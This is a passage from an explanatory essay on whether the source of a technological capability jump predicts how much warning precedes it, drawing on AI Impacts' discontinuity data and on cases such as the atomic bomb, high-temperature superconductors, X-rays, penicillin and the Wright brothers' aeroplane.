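# Does the source of a capability jump predict how much warning precedes it?

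## What counts as a jump, a source and a warning?

A capability jump is an advance that takes some measure of ability far above where the earlier trend would have put it by that date. Most technologies improve in small steps, but occasionally a single development puts one decades or centuries ahead of its trend. Until 1858, the fastest way to send a short message from New York to London was by ship, which took more than a week. That year, a telegraph cable carried one across in under a day. In 1945, the first nuclear weapons released over two thousand times as much energy per kilogram as the best earlier explosive.

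Military planners study such leaps because a rival might make one. More recently, people who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) have begun studying them too, because an AI system far more capable than anyone expected could leave governments and companies little time to prepare. How much time they have may depend on what caused the jump. One plausible guess is that a laboratory discovery comes without notice, while a giant construction project shows up in budgets beforehand. Testing this against history requires ways to measure jumps, sort their causes and date the warnings, and the choices made in each step can change the answer.

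### Measuring a jump in years

AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, has collected many measured jumps, which it calls "discontinuities". Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) covers 38 trends that the researchers picked because they looked likely to contain jumps.

The researchers calculate the size of a jump by simple extrapolation. For each new record, they work out how fast the measure had been improving and how many years the advance would have taken at that rate, then subtract the years that passed since the previous record. In a made-up example from AI Impacts, a measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been growing by two units a year, and a new device now raises it to 800. The extra 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate. Five years have passed, so the jump is 95 years.

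Because the method subtracts the elapsed time, a field that stands still for a century and then makes the whole century's expected progress at once has only returned to its trend. That does not count as a jump (AI Impacts, 2019), though people who had got used to the standstill might well see it as one.

Stating the size of a jump in years lets us compare bridges with explosives, but it also makes the result very sensitive to how slow the earlier progress was. The Eiffel Tower, at 300 metres, was less than twice as tall as the previous record holder, the Washington Monument. It still counts as a jump of roughly 10,000 years in the record for the tallest structure ever built, because that record had hardly moved since the pyramids. The tower is a jump of 54 years if we instead track the tallest freestanding structure standing at the time, a height that can decrease when a building collapses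 or burns.

AI Impacts calls jumps of 10 to 100 years "moderate" and jumps of at least 100 years "large". It also calls a jump "robust" if a researcher who looked at the earlier data judged that the new point lay clearly outside any plausible continuation of them. A jump can be large without being robust. Argon flashes, a very bright light source driven by explosives, beat the earlier trend in light intensity by about 1,000 years in 1943. But Katja Grace, who worked on the investigation, did not think the departure from the trend was clear enough to call robust (*Discontinuous progress in history*, 2020). Ten events were both large and robust, and the best known is nuclear weapons.

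The size of a jump, measured in years of earlier progress, depends heavily on the trend assumed for that progress, as nuclear weapons show. An explosive's relative effectiveness is the weight of TNT that would do the same job as one unit of the explosive, so a value of 2 means twice as powerful as TNT for its weight. Gunpowder had a value of 0.5 in about the year 800, the best explosive of 1942 had 1.85, and "Fat Man", one of the first nuclear bombs, had about 4,500 in 1945. Converting that last increase into years requires choosing a trend for the earlier progress. An exponential trend grows by the same percentage every year, and a linear trend by the same amount.

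| Step | Exponential trend | Linear trend |
|---|---|---|
| Progress from 800 to 1942 | a factor of 3.7 | 1.35 units |
| Rate over those 1,142 years | about 0.115% a year | about 0.0012 units a year |
| Advance from 1942 to 1945 | a factor of about 2,430 | about 4,498 units |
| Years needed at the old rate | about 6,805 | about 3.8 million |
| Size after subtracting 3 elapsed years | about 6,800 years | about 3.8 million years |

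The exponential column uses a ratio of logarithms. ln(4,500 ÷ 1.85) is about 5.96 times ln(1.85 ÷ 0.5), and multiplying 1,142 years by that ratio gives 6,805 years. The linear column uses ordinary division. From the same three data points, the two methods give sizes that differ by a factor of more than 500.

AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* uses the exponential version and reports a jump of about seven thousand years. It also reports a result that leaves out the early gunpowder figure, which is still over three thousand years. The bomb was a large jump on every reading. The exact number is much less reliable, so it would be a mistake to conclude that the bomb was fifty times more surprising than a jump of 140 years.

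In other cases, whether there was much of a jump at all depends on the choice of trend. The *Great Eastern*, a British steamship of 1858, weighed about five times as much as any ship before it. No long series exists for the size of ships in general, so the researchers compared it with the Royal Navy's largest warships, and it was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend. But the warships had been growing faster than exponentially, along something close to a hyperbola, a curve that steepens until it heads for infinity at a definite date, in this case the late 1860s. Grace found that the *Great Eastern* was only 11 or 13 years ahead of that curve. A shipbuilder who had extrapolated the exponential in 1850 would have found the ship astonishing, while one who had extrapolated the hyperbola would have expected something like it within a couple of decades. Choosing a trend therefore involves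 judging what people at the time could have foreseen, so measuring jumps and dating warnings are less separate than they look.

Whether something counts as a jump also depends on the measure. The atomic bomb did not clearly improve explosive power per dollar in 1945. AI Impacts estimates that TNT cost about $10,500 per ton in 1920, in 2014 dollars. On the same basis, it puts each additional early atomic bomb at $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent, or $111,000 if the cost of the whole project is spread over the bombs produced by 1946. The comparison is rough because the TNT figure covers only the explosive material. The first Atlantic telegraph is a clearer example. It was so slow that a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship, so it was a jump only for short messages. People prepare for a particular ability, so any claim about warning has to specify which one.

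### Three sources

The source of a jump is whatever set it off. It can be a newly discovered phenomenon, a new idea or a concentrated investment.

A newly discovered phenomenon is a previously unknown fact of nature that makes a new ability possible. Superconductors, materials that lose all electrical resistance when cold enough, are an example. Physicists had understood the accepted theory to rule out superconduction above about 30 kelvin (30 degrees above absolute zero). In 1986 researchers found it at around that limit in a ceramic, an unexpected kind of material. The next year a related ceramic, YBa2Cu3O7, superconducted at over 90 kelvin, a jump of 140 years.

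A new idea is a concept, design principle or algorithm that gets more out of known facts and materials. One possible example is the George Washington Bridge in New York, finished in 1931, which had a main span of about 3,500 feet when the record was 1,850. Its deck was unusually thin for its length, and a new theory of how suspension bridges behave let the designers leave out the usual stiffening trusses. Grace is not sure that the theory explains the jump. The crossing was also unusually valuable, which may have justified unusual spending.

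A concentrated investment is an unusually large effort that applies mostly known methods at a scale nobody had paid for before. One example is the *Great Eastern*, a ship designed by Isambard Kingdom Brunel. As far as Grace could tell, it existed because Brunel thought such a ship would be good to have. Demand never caught up with it, and it ran at a loss for years.

Real cases are seldom this clear-cut. For nuclear weapons, Grace lists four features that might have contributed to the jump: a new physical phenomenon (fission, the splitting of atomic nuclei), a massive investment (about $23 billion in 2018 dollars for the Manhattan Project, the wartime American programme that built the bomb), late understanding, and a threshold. Two of the four are sources, and the bomb had both. "Late understanding" means that people grasped the possibility only when it was already worth pursuing on a huge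 scale. That describes how much warning there was, so it cannot also explain the warning.

A threshold is a level that gradual progress must pass before it shows up in the measure of interest. The fourth feature on Grace's list refers to the critical mass, the minimum amount of material that will sustain a nuclear chain reaction. This threshold may have contributed little to the size of the jump, which AI Impacts traces mainly to the gap between the energies in chemical and nuclear reactions, a gap that exists with or without a chain reaction. Aviation is a clearer example. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 had a top speed of about 30 miles an hour, close to the average speed of the record-holding ocean liner in 1909, but it could not fly nearly as far as the 1,600 miles needed to cross the Atlantic. Over the next sixteen years, aeroplanes gained both speed and range. The first to cross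 non-stop, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the fastest liner, so years of steady improvement appeared in the transatlantic record all at once. Someone following aircraft range would have had plenty of notice of this jump, which earlier crossing times gave no sign of.

When a jump has more than one source, a workable rule is to classify it by the source that came first and record the others beside it. Under this rule, nuclear weapons belong with newly discovered phenomena. The rule is a convention, and a critic who thinks the money mattered more than the physics could classify them differently. With only ten large, robust events, reclassifying one is enough to change the overall pattern.

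Defence analysts have their own categories of technological surprise. The Defense Science Board (2009), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, distinguished surprises that come from adopting new technology, fielding known technology unexpectedly fast, and using existing equipment in new ways. It noted that a surprise can combine these. The National Academies' *Technology Surprise* (2026) uses a list from the Defense Intelligence Agency: breakthroughs, secret advances that come to light, progress faster than anticipated, and new applications. Langan Riekhof and Lin (2026), in *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise*, order their categories by stages in a technology's life, from its emergence to its spread and its distant side effects.

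These lists suit people whose job is to avoid surprise, but they can't show whether the cause of a jump predicts its warning, because a category such as "progress faster than anticipated" includes short warning in its definition. A source must be identifiable without knowing whether anyone was surprised. For example, the National Academies list stealth aircraft under breakthroughs, but the aircraft came out of a highly classified American programme of the 1970s and could as easily be listed under secret advances. Sorted by source, they are a new idea that drew on the work of a Soviet physicist, Pyotr Ufimtsev. The secrecy affects who had warning, which should be recorded separately from the source.

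### Dating the warning

Warning time is the time between the first sign that a jump is coming and the jump itself. Both ends are ambiguous, because a technology does not arrive on a single day. Four dates pin most cases down:

- The source event, when somebody makes the discovery, has the idea or decides on the outsized investment.
- The commitment to build, when somebody with sufficient means decides to pay for a working version.
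- The first demonstration, when the thing works once.
- The first use that mattered, when it changes something for people outside the project.

The remaining work is what people still have to build, test or pay for between the source event and that first use. For a concentrated investment, the first two dates roughly coincide, since the decision to spend is itself the source. Counting from the source event can therefore understate the warning before an investment, because it leaves out the years of lobbying and fundraising that often come earlier and that outsiders may be able to see. Looking for earlier signs in every case is safer than assuming that warning starts with the source.

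The last two dates, demonstration and practical use, are often far apart. The Atlantic cable of 1858 failed within weeks, and lasting service began only with its successor in 1866, so a shipping or news business that had ignored every earlier sign still had eight years to adapt. Korzekwa (2022), in *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, considers such a gap normal. The first ship to cross the Atlantic under steam was slower than a fast sailing ship, and the first apparatus for purifying penicillin did not make enough to save the first patient. His clearest exception is the atomic bomb. The Manhattan Project needed a usable weapon quickly, in secret and from very scarce material, so its scientists solved many of the practical problems before they tested anything. This exception matters more here than the usual pattern because it shows that a determined effort can nearly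 eliminate the time between demonstration and use. Korzekwa bases these patterns on his impressions from years of case studies, and he gives about even odds that at least one of them is mostly wrong.

The amount of warning can also depend on who is being warned, so some cases have no single answer. On 9 October 1903 the *New York Times* published an article that put a working flying machine one million to ten million years away. On the same day, according to the Defense Science Board, Orville Wright noted in his diary that assembly had begun. Insiders had a good idea of what was coming when the newspaper's readers had none.

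A second distinction, between available and recognised warning, is independent of the one between insiders and the public. Available warning starts when an informed observer could have seen the jump coming, and recognised warning starts when those who had to prepare did see it, which can be years later. The Board examined events that had surprised the United States, from Pearl Harbor to the roadside bombs of the Iraq war, and concluded that someone had foreseen nearly every one. Betts similarly argues in *Surprise Attack* that intelligence services seldom failed to warn of attacks in mid-twentieth-century wars, and that the attacks came as a surprise because political leaders disbelieved the warnings. Most of this evidence concerns attacks and crises, so it applies only partly to new technologies, although the gap between knowing and acting has little to do with the kind of threat.

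Recognition also comes in degrees. Ikani (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, breaks a warning into three parts that can succeed or fail separately: whether the analysis is accurate and timely, whether it reaches the right people, and whether those people are receptive. American officials in the late 1940s had no doubt that the Soviet Union was working on an atomic bomb, but the test of August 1949 came at least five years earlier than intelligence estimates had anticipated. That counts as recognised warning of the event but a failure of warning about its timing. The firmest evidence of recognition is something people did beforehand, such as adding a budget line, giving an order or changing a plan, because people tend to remember foreseeing an event more clearly than they did.

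Available warning can be misused in the opposite way. If one correct prediction is enough, almost every jump in history came with ample warning, because somebody has predicted nearly everything. The Defense Science Board observed that the accurate forecasts were often among hundreds of others that looked about as valid. A real discovery can also look much like a mistake when it is first announced. Langan Riekhof and Lin cite cold fusion, the claim that nuclear fusion could take place under ordinary conditions. Had it been true, its announcement would now be the source event of a revolution in energy. Specialists can't reliably pick out the right possibility either. According to Korzekwa, few of the researchers racing to build the first laser expected the winning design to work. Available warning should therefore start only when an informed observer, with the knowledge of the time, had good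 reason to rank this possibility above its rivals. Historians can disagree about that date by years, so a difference of a few months between two cases means very little.

### The claim to test

If the source of a jump predicts its warning time, jumps with the same source should have had broadly similar warning times, with larger differences between the three groups than within them. Common sense suggests that discoveries and ideas come with little warning and large investments with a good deal more. A fair test judges every case by what informed outsiders could have known, and measures warning time to the same end point, preferably the first use that mattered.

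The claim fails if warning times in the three groups largely overlap. It also fails if the difference between groups disappears among cases with similar amounts of remaining work, because the source would then only reflect how much people still had to build. For example, a discovery that required new factories could give years of warning, while an idea that ran on existing equipment could give almost none.

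## How much notice came with newly discovered phenomena?

Nobody can forecast an unknown fact of nature, but people usually have to do a good deal of work before a discovery changes anything, so the discovery itself serves as the warning. The length of that warning varies widely. Doctors were using X-rays within weeks of hearing about them. The first nuclear explosion came six and a half years after the discovery of fission, and penicillin took about fifteen years to reach patients in large numbers.

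### Atomic energy before fission

Physicists knew long before 1938 that atoms held a great deal of energy. In 1903 the chemist Frederick Soddy described the earth as a storehouse of explosives that might need only a detonator, and H. G. Wells put atomic bombs in a novel in 1914. Badash, Hodes and Tiddens (1986), in *Nuclear Fission*, traced this discussion over four decades and found past and future Nobel laureates on both sides of it.

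The arithmetic supported the sceptics of atomic energy. In 1932 two colleagues of Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, split lithium nuclei by firing protons at them. Each split released about 17 million electronvolts (a unit of energy used for single particles), but only about one proton in a hundred million caused a split. With protons of one million electronvolts, each split therefore took about 100 trillion electronvolts, roughly six million times the energy it released. In September 1933 Rutherford said that anyone who thought we could use atomic energy "with the means at present at our disposal" was "talking moonshine".

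That was true of the means then available, but Rutherford did not rule out others. In January 1936 he told an audience that slow neutrons opened up new possibilities, if somebody could find a way to make them in quantity using little energy. Neutrons carry no electric charge, so nuclei do not repel them.

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had recently fled Nazi Germany for London, was bothered by the moonshine remark, and in 1933 he found a way around the arithmetic. If an element released two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, those two could set off two more nuclei, which would set off four, and so on. Eighty doublings would reach as many nuclei as there are atoms in half a kilogram of uranium. The experimenter would have to supply only the first neutron, so the accelerators' poor aim would no longer matter. Szilard applied for a patent on this chain reaction in 1934 and later assigned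 it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret.

Szilard's 1933 idea of a nuclear chain reaction gave little warning of the atomic bomb, because an informed observer at the time had little reason to rank it above rival ideas. Szilard knew what property an element would need to sustain a chain reaction, but had no evidence that any element had it. His early candidates, beryllium and indium, were both wrong. He had thought harder about the problem than anyone else, yet after five years he had no idea that a chain reaction was close. In the last days of 1938 he wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw his patent, at about the time that chemists in Berlin were finding the reaction he had been looking for. He cancelled the request a month later.

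The Soviet physicist Lev Landau said in 1934 that nuclear energy could be harnessed if a reaction were found in which neutrons released more neutrons, and Frédéric Joliot-Curie predicted explosive chain reactions in his 1935 Nobel lecture. But Niels Bohr said in 1936 that the goal of harnessing nuclear energy looked more remote the more physicists learned about nuclear reactions. Landau and Joliot-Curie turned out to be right, but they had no better evidence than Bohr did.

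Fission had been happening in laboratories since 1934, when Enrico Fermi's group in Rome bombarded uranium with neutrons. Fermi and others took the resulting radioactivity for a sign of new elements heavier than uranium, and chemists spent four years trying to identify them. The German chemist Ida Noddack suggested in 1934 that the nucleus might have broken into large pieces, but physicists ignored her. The discovery surprised nearly everyone. Badash and colleagues attribute this to forty years of experiments in which nobody had seen a nucleus throw off anything larger than an alpha particle, a cluster of two protons and two neutrons. The date of the discovery was therefore partly an accident, and the world could have had four more years of notice.

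### From the laboratory to the bomb

In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found that uranium hit by neutrons produced barium, an element a little over half as heavy. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch worked out why over Christmas. When Frisch told Niels Bohr, Bohr said, "Oh, what fools we have been!" A heavy nucleus behaves somewhat like a drop of liquid, and a neutron can stretch it until the positive charges at the two ends push it apart. This releases about 200 million electronvolts, compared with only a few electronvolts for the most energetic chemical reactions.

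Other laboratories could repeat the experiment almost at once. At Berkeley, two physicists detected fission a day after one of them read about it in a newspaper. Their colleague Robert Oppenheimer first presented a proof that fission was impossible, but he changed his mind when he saw the evidence and was soon talking about bombs.

Physicists looking at the same evidence disagreed widely about whether anyone could build a bomb. Around 1 February 1939, Szilard asked Fermi, then at Columbia University, to keep fission research secret. Fermi replied, "Nuts!" He thought a chain reaction was only a remote possibility, and when the physicist Isidor Rabi asked what he meant by "remote", he said 10 percent, according to If Anyone Builds It's *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*. Rabi did not consider 10 percent remote. In Szilard's later account, quoted by the historian Spencer Weart in *Scientists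 with a secret*, both men wanted to be conservative, but Fermi thought that meant playing down the possibility, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the worst and taking precautions.

By mid-March 1939, teams in Paris and New York had found that splitting uranium releases neutrons, and on 22 April the Paris team published an estimate of about 3.5 per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). A chain reaction keeps going if, on average, at least one neutron from each fission splits another nucleus.

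Governments then acted within days. On 26 April a British minister asked the Treasury and the Foreign Office to secure as much Belgian uranium as they could. On 29 April a conference called by the German education ministry decided to collect all the uranium in the country. Judging by these actions, two governments had recognised the warning within about four months of the discovery.

In 1939, most physicists doubted that a bomb was practical. They thought it would need either tons of natural uranium or an impossibly large amount of uranium-235, the rare form that splits most readily. Uranium-235 makes up only 0.7 percent of natural uranium and is chemically almost identical to the rest. Bohr told colleagues in April that it "would take the entire efforts of a country" to make a bomb. He judged the scale of the job fairly well but wrongly assumed that no country would take it on. When war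 broke out in September, the British government's chief scientific adviser did not believe that anyone could make a bomb. In the United States, Albert Einstein's letter to President Roosevelt led to a committee and $6,000 for materials.

Frisch and Rudolf Peierls changed the outlook in the spring of 1940 by calculating that a bomb would need only a few kilograms of uranium-235. A committee of British physicists, code-named MAUD, checked the argument and reported in July 1941 that 25 pounds would be enough. The historian David Holloway recalls that the report put the time needed at something like two to three years (*David Holloway's Interview*, National Museum of Nuclear Science & History). Roosevelt heard the findings in October 1941 and told his advisers to go ahead. The US Army took over the work in 1942 as the Manhattan Project, and that December Fermi's team in Chicago ran the first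 controlled chain reaction. The first nuclear explosion, the Trinity test, followed on 16 July 1945, four years after the MAUD report and three weeks before the bombing of Hiroshima.

How much warning this amounts to depends on whose sign we count:

| Sign | Who had it | Time before Hiroshima |
|---|---|---|
| Idea of a neutron chain reaction, 1933 | Szilard and the few people he told | almost 12 years |
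| Discovery of fission, December 1938 | physicists everywhere by February 1939 | over 6½ years |
| Published neutron count, April 1939 | physicists and a few officials | over 6 years |
| Frisch-Peierls memorandum, spring 1940 | a small British circle | over 5 years |
| MAUD report, July 1941 | British leaders, then American leaders and Soviet intelligence | 4 years |
| Manhattan Project, 1942 | insiders and spies | about 3 years |
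| Trinity test, July 1945 | insiders and a few allied leaders | 3 weeks |

The start of available warning can reasonably be dated to between April 1939 and 1941. The earlier date may be too generous. The Nuclear Weapon Archive's *Statement Of The Problem*, a chapter from the American government's official account of the project, notes that even in the summer of 1940 scientists could not tell whether a chain reaction was achievable. By 1941, however, a good physicist could see without secret information that a bomb was feasible. Peierls had hesitated to draw attention to the subject, but had published a paper on how to calculate the critical mass. Two physicists in Leningrad, Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton, used it to work out that a bomb would need about 10 kilograms of uranium-235. The German invasion in June 1941 stopped them from publishing. Experts outside the American and British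 projects therefore had at least four years of available warning.

### Secrecy and the silence of the journals

Press reports in 1939 warned the public that nuclear weapons might be possible. In February, *Science News Letter*, an American magazine, was apparently the first publication to connect fission with explosives, although it told readers to discount talk of blowing up the world. In May, a *New York Times* reporter wrote that a tiny amount of uranium-235 could blow a hole a hundred miles wide. Badash and colleagues conclude that any literate person in 1939 could have known that nuclear weapons were conceivable. But newspapers had been announcing the age of atomic energy since the discovery of radium, so an ordinary reader had no good way to tell that this time was different.

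Szilard tried to stop the flow of results almost as soon as it began. In March 1939 he and his friends persuaded Fermi to delay publication and won support from several American laboratories and leading British physicists. Joliot-Curie's team in Paris refused, partly because a press release about a different, harmless effect had given them the impression that the key result was already public in America. Weart argues that the French paper of 22 April then set off official research programmes in Britain and Germany, and perhaps in the Soviet Union. Open publication had given everyone notice, including the German government, which Szilard feared most.

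Scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission after the war began, but those in the United States continued until mid-1940, when the physicist Gregory Breit persuaded journal editors to send him uranium papers before printing them. No government ordered this. Scientists held back two especially useful results that year: that carbon could serve in a reactor because it absorbs very few neutrons, and that a reactor would produce a new element, later named plutonium, that should also work in a bomb. German scientists measured carbon for themselves, got the wrong answer and turned to heavy water, which they could never get enough of. Secrecy therefore slowed Germany's project as well as hiding the American one.

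The silence itself was visible, though. TIME reported that American scientific publications had adopted "voluntary censorship" and that the *Physical Review* had shrunk from two issues a month to one. In 1940, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov had helped discover that uranium occasionally splits without any neutron hitting it. JF Ptak Science Books quotes a claim that the lack of any American response to this finding helped convince Soviet scientists that a bomb project was under way. In 1942, while serving in the Soviet forces, Flyorov got hold of recent foreign journals and saw that the nuclear articles had vanished, which only someone who knew what the journals should have contained would notice. He decided that Western scientists must be working on a weapon and wrote to Stalin, as Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров* relates.

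The letter may not have changed anything. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov* says it is unclear whether Stalin ever saw it, and an article in The New York Review of Books points out that Soviet intelligence already had the MAUD report. According to Holloway, that report reached Moscow in October 1941 and nobody acted on it. The German army was approaching the city, and Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police, suspected that the material was a trap. Soviet officials also had contrary advice from leading Soviet scientists, who, according to a document at the Wilson Center, rejected a proposal for a uranium weapon as impractical. In 1941 the government chose not to start a military programme. Stalin approved a project to study the question only in September 1942, almost a year after the MAUD report's warning reached Moscow.

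### Superconductors above the supposed limit

Before high-temperature superconductors were discovered, the accepted theory suggested that such a jump was unlikely. John Bardeen, Leon Cooper and Robert Schrieffer had explained superconductivity in 1957. In their theory, an electron moving through a metal pulls the positively charged atoms slightly towards it, and the resulting concentration of positive charge attracts a second electron. The two form a pair. When the metal is cold enough, the pairs move together without resistance, but heat breaks them up.

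In the simplest version of the theory, the highest temperature at which a material superconducts is about 1.13 × Θ × e^(−1/λ), where Θ is a temperature that reflects how fast the atoms vibrate and λ measures how strongly electrons attract each other. For a metal with Θ at 300 kelvin, a λ of 0.3 gives 12 kelvin and a λ of 0.4 gives 28. The formula is reliable only when λ is small, so it does not show that a material with a large enough λ could superconduct at any temperature. In real metals, a stronger pull between electrons and atoms also softens the crystal, which slows its vibrations, and eventually changes its structure. Physicists estimated that these effects would prevent superconductivity above about 30 kelvin.

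The evidence seemed to support the estimated limit on superconducting temperatures, since the record had risen slowly from about 4 kelvin in 1911 to 23 in 1973 and then stopped. A careful reader could have noticed that the estimate covered only one mechanism in familiar kinds of material, but would have had little reason to expect a higher record from ceramics, most of which barely conduct electricity.

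Early in 1986, Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller, at IBM's laboratory near Zurich, found superconductivity at about 35 kelvin in a copper-based ceramic. They published that September, under a title that began with "Possible". The material was surprising, but the rise in temperature was modest, and AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* puts it only 26 years ahead of the trend. After a group in Tokyo confirmed the result late in the year, many laboratories began trying related compounds. By early 1987, researchers in the United States had reached 93 kelvin with YBa2Cu3O7, which has yttrium in place of the original ceramic's lanthanum. At the earlier rate of 0.41 kelvin a year, the extra 58 kelvin would have taken about 141 years. It took one year, which gives the jump of 140 years. By 1988 the record was about 125 kelvin.

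The discovery of superconductivity at 35 kelvin gave Bednorz and Müller about a year's warning of the jump to 93 kelvin, and gave anyone who read their paper when it appeared roughly five months. A modest laboratory could make a new ceramic in days by grinding powders together and baking them, so little slowed researchers down once they believed the first result.

The electricity industry had two decades of warning from the same discovery, compared with a few months for physicists. A material that superconducts at 93 kelvin can be cooled with liquid nitrogen, which is much cheaper than the liquid helium that older superconductors needed. But the new ceramics were brittle, and companies needed years to learn how to make long, flexible wires from them. A utility on Long Island did not begin sending power through a superconducting transmission cable until 2008.

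### X-rays and penicillin

X-rays came with less notice than any of these. Wilhelm Röntgen noticed them in Würzburg on 8 November 1895, when a screen across the room glowed while he was running current through a covered glass tube. He worked alone for seven weeks, submitted a paper on 28 December and posted copies to colleagues on New Year's Day. A Vienna newspaper had reported the discovery by 5 January. Within about a week John Hall-Edwards, a doctor in Birmingham, had X-rayed a needle stuck in a person's hand, and in February he used an X-ray picture to guide an operation.

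This was possible because physics laboratories across Europe and America already owned the equipment. For the same reason, people had been producing X-rays for years without knowing it. William Crookes, after whom the tubes were named, had complained about fogged photographic plates. In 1890 a physicist in Philadelphia accidentally made an X-ray picture of two coins and could not explain it. The size of this jump can't sensibly be measured in years, because doctors had no earlier trend in seeing through living flesh. But it clearly left them no time to prepare for the dangers. Hall-Edwards developed severe radiation injuries and lost his left arm in 1908.

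The history of penicillin is usually told as a story of delay. Alexander Fleming noticed in September 1928 that a mould was killing bacteria in one of his dishes, and he published the finding in 1929. Korzekwa attributes most of the ten-year delay after that to scepticism and confusion about penicillin's chemistry and its value as a treatment. Researchers agreed that the mould made an antibacterial substance but disagreed about how stable it was, what it dissolved in and whether it would work inside the body. Fleming insisted that it was suitable only for surface infections. Chemists who tried to purify it in the early 1930s found that it kept breaking down.

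Howard Florey and Ernst Chain began working on penicillin at Oxford in 1939. In May 1940 they gave it to four of eight infected mice, and only those four lived. Their first seriously ill patient, a policeman, improved in February 1941 but died after the supply ran out, even though the doctors had been recovering the drug from his urine. The remaining problem was making enough of it. American government and company laboratories found better ways to grow the mould and then more productive strains, and by the Normandy landings of June 1944 there was enough for the Allied wounded.

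Counting all the years since 1928 as warning would overstate the notice. Fleming's paper described an unstable substance that might help with wounds, and a hospital planner who read it had no strong reason to expect a revolution in medicine. The mouse results, published in the *Lancet* in August 1940, gave a much stronger reason, a little under four years before large-scale use. Penicillin is also better evidence about delays than about jumps, since Grace and her colleagues found no trend in which it had caused a discontinuity.

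### Why some discoveries took longer

| Case | Source event | Commitment to build | First demonstration | First use that mattered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays | November 1895 | none needed | December 1895 | January to February 1896 |
| High-temperature superconductors | early 1986 | from 1987, for wire | early 1987, at 93 kelvin | 2000s, in power grids |
| Fission bomb | December 1938 | 1941 to 1942 | July 1945 | August 1945 |
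| Penicillin | September 1928 | 1939 to 1941 | 1940 in mice, 1941 in a patient | 1943 to 1944 |

How easily other people could repeat a discovery doesn't explain the differences in warning well. Physicists reproduced fission about as quickly as they had reproduced X-rays, yet the bomb still took more than six years. Easy reproduction shortens the warning only when the laboratory demonstration is already close to what people want. An X-ray photograph of bones was useful immediately, but a pulse on a screen showing that one uranium nucleus had split was a long way from a weapon.

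The amount of work left after a discovery better explains how much notice people had. Röntgen's readers had almost nothing left to build. The bomb and penicillin each depended on a substance that was extremely scarce at first, and people had to build new industrial plants to get enough of it. Scarcity also gave outsiders something to watch. Governments were trying to buy up uranium in April 1939, long before any had decided to make a bomb.

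The amount of work remaining does not by itself determine how many years a project will take, because a richer or more frightened builder can finish it faster. If the United States had not been at war, the same physics would probably have led to a bomb considerably later than 1945. An outsider in 1940 who judged the remaining work correctly but assumed a peacetime budget would have greatly overestimated the time left.

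When experts doubt a discovery, both the people who might develop it and the people who might prepare for it hold back, so disbelief lengthens the time between discovery and use but makes that time less useful. Penicillin sat largely idle for ten years, and hospitals gained nothing from the delay because they did not know that anything was coming. Something similar happened on a smaller scale with fission between the autumn of 1939 and the MAUD report. A long gap between discovery and use can look like ample warning even when hardly anyone had a chance to prepare.

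A new phenomenon usually gives no useful warning before its discovery, but often gives some afterwards. People had imagined atomic bombs decades early, and X-rays and fission had both occurred unnoticed in laboratories for years, but nobody could have used these hints to predict what was coming or when. After discovery, there was some warning for fission and penicillin but hardly any for X-rays. For superconductors, the answer depends on whether we care about the temperature record or the power cable. All four cases are famous successes, so the comparison leaves out discoveries that, like cold fusion, looked promising and came to nothing.

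The time from discovery to first important use ranged from under three months to about two decades in the four cases. Someone who knew in January 1939 only that physicists had found a new phenomenon could have said almost nothing about when to expect a bomb. The most useful fact would have been how much uranium-235 a bomb needed, which nobody worked out correctly for another year.

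## How much notice came with new ideas?

A new idea needs no new facts or materials, so somebody could in principle have had it years earlier, and outsiders have little to watch for until somebody does. The Wright brothers needed four years to turn their ideas about control into a powered aeroplane, and almost five more passed before most of the world believed them. In mathematics, an idea can improve on a record by the equivalent of centuries of ordinary progress as soon as somebody proves it, and still have no practical use.

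### The Wright brothers

When Wilbur and Orville Wright began working on flight in Dayton, Ohio, in 1899, other people had already worked out much of what an aeroplane needs. Otto Lilienthal had made about two thousand glides in Germany, and petrol engines were getting lighter. But nobody had a good way to control the machine in the air. Lilienthal steered by swinging his body, and he died in 1896 after failing to recover from a stall. In September 1901, Wilbur told a meeting of engineers in Chicago that wings and engines were largely solved problems, and that "the age of flying machines will have arrived" once somebody solved balance and steering.

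The Wright brothers let the pilot tilt, pitch and turn the machine separately. Twisting the wings gave one side more lift, which banked the aeroplane, and a small horizontal surface at the front raised or lowered the nose. The twist also increased the drag on the rising side and swung the nose the wrong way, so in 1902 they added a movable rudder. They made hundreds of glides with the complete system that autumn and applied for a patent on it in March 1903, nine months before their first powered flight.

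Money doesn't explain the Wrights' success. They had spent about $1,000, while Samuel Langley, the head of the Smithsonian Institution, had $50,000 from the US War Department. Langley also had an engine about four times as powerful as theirs, but no comparable system of control. His aeroplane fell into the Potomac on 7 October 1903 and again on 8 December. (The *New York Times* article that put flight at least a million years away was a comment on the October failure.) The Wrights made four flights on 17 December, the longest lasting 59 seconds.

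By October 1905 the Wright brothers could fly 24 miles in 39 minutes, circling a pasture beside a tram line in view of passengers and neighbours. One of the first eyewitness accounts had appeared that January in a beekeeping magazine. The War Department turned down their offers in 1905. In January 1906 *Scientific American* doubted the story because reporters would surely have found out about such flights. It accepted the story later that year, after writing to people who had watched the flights.

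The Wrights made it easier for people to doubt their claims. They feared that competitors would copy their machine and refused to show it to buyers without a contract. They also did not fly between October 1905 and May 1908. European opinion changed on 8 August 1908, when Wilbur flew for less than two minutes near Le Mans and French aviators saw how tightly he could turn.

Warning was therefore available to an informed observer by 1905 at the latest, but most governments recognised it only in 1908. The delay probably did them little harm, because aeroplanes still needed better engines, more range and factories to build them. Armies first used aeroplanes in war in 1911 and in large numbers from 1914.

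### A thousand years of progress in matrix multiplication

An algorithm is a step-by-step method for solving a problem. When progress is measured by the number of steps, a proof can set a new record without anyone having to build anything. The clearest recent example is matrix multiplication, a calculation on square grids of numbers that makes up much of the computing in graphics, weather forecasting and AI.

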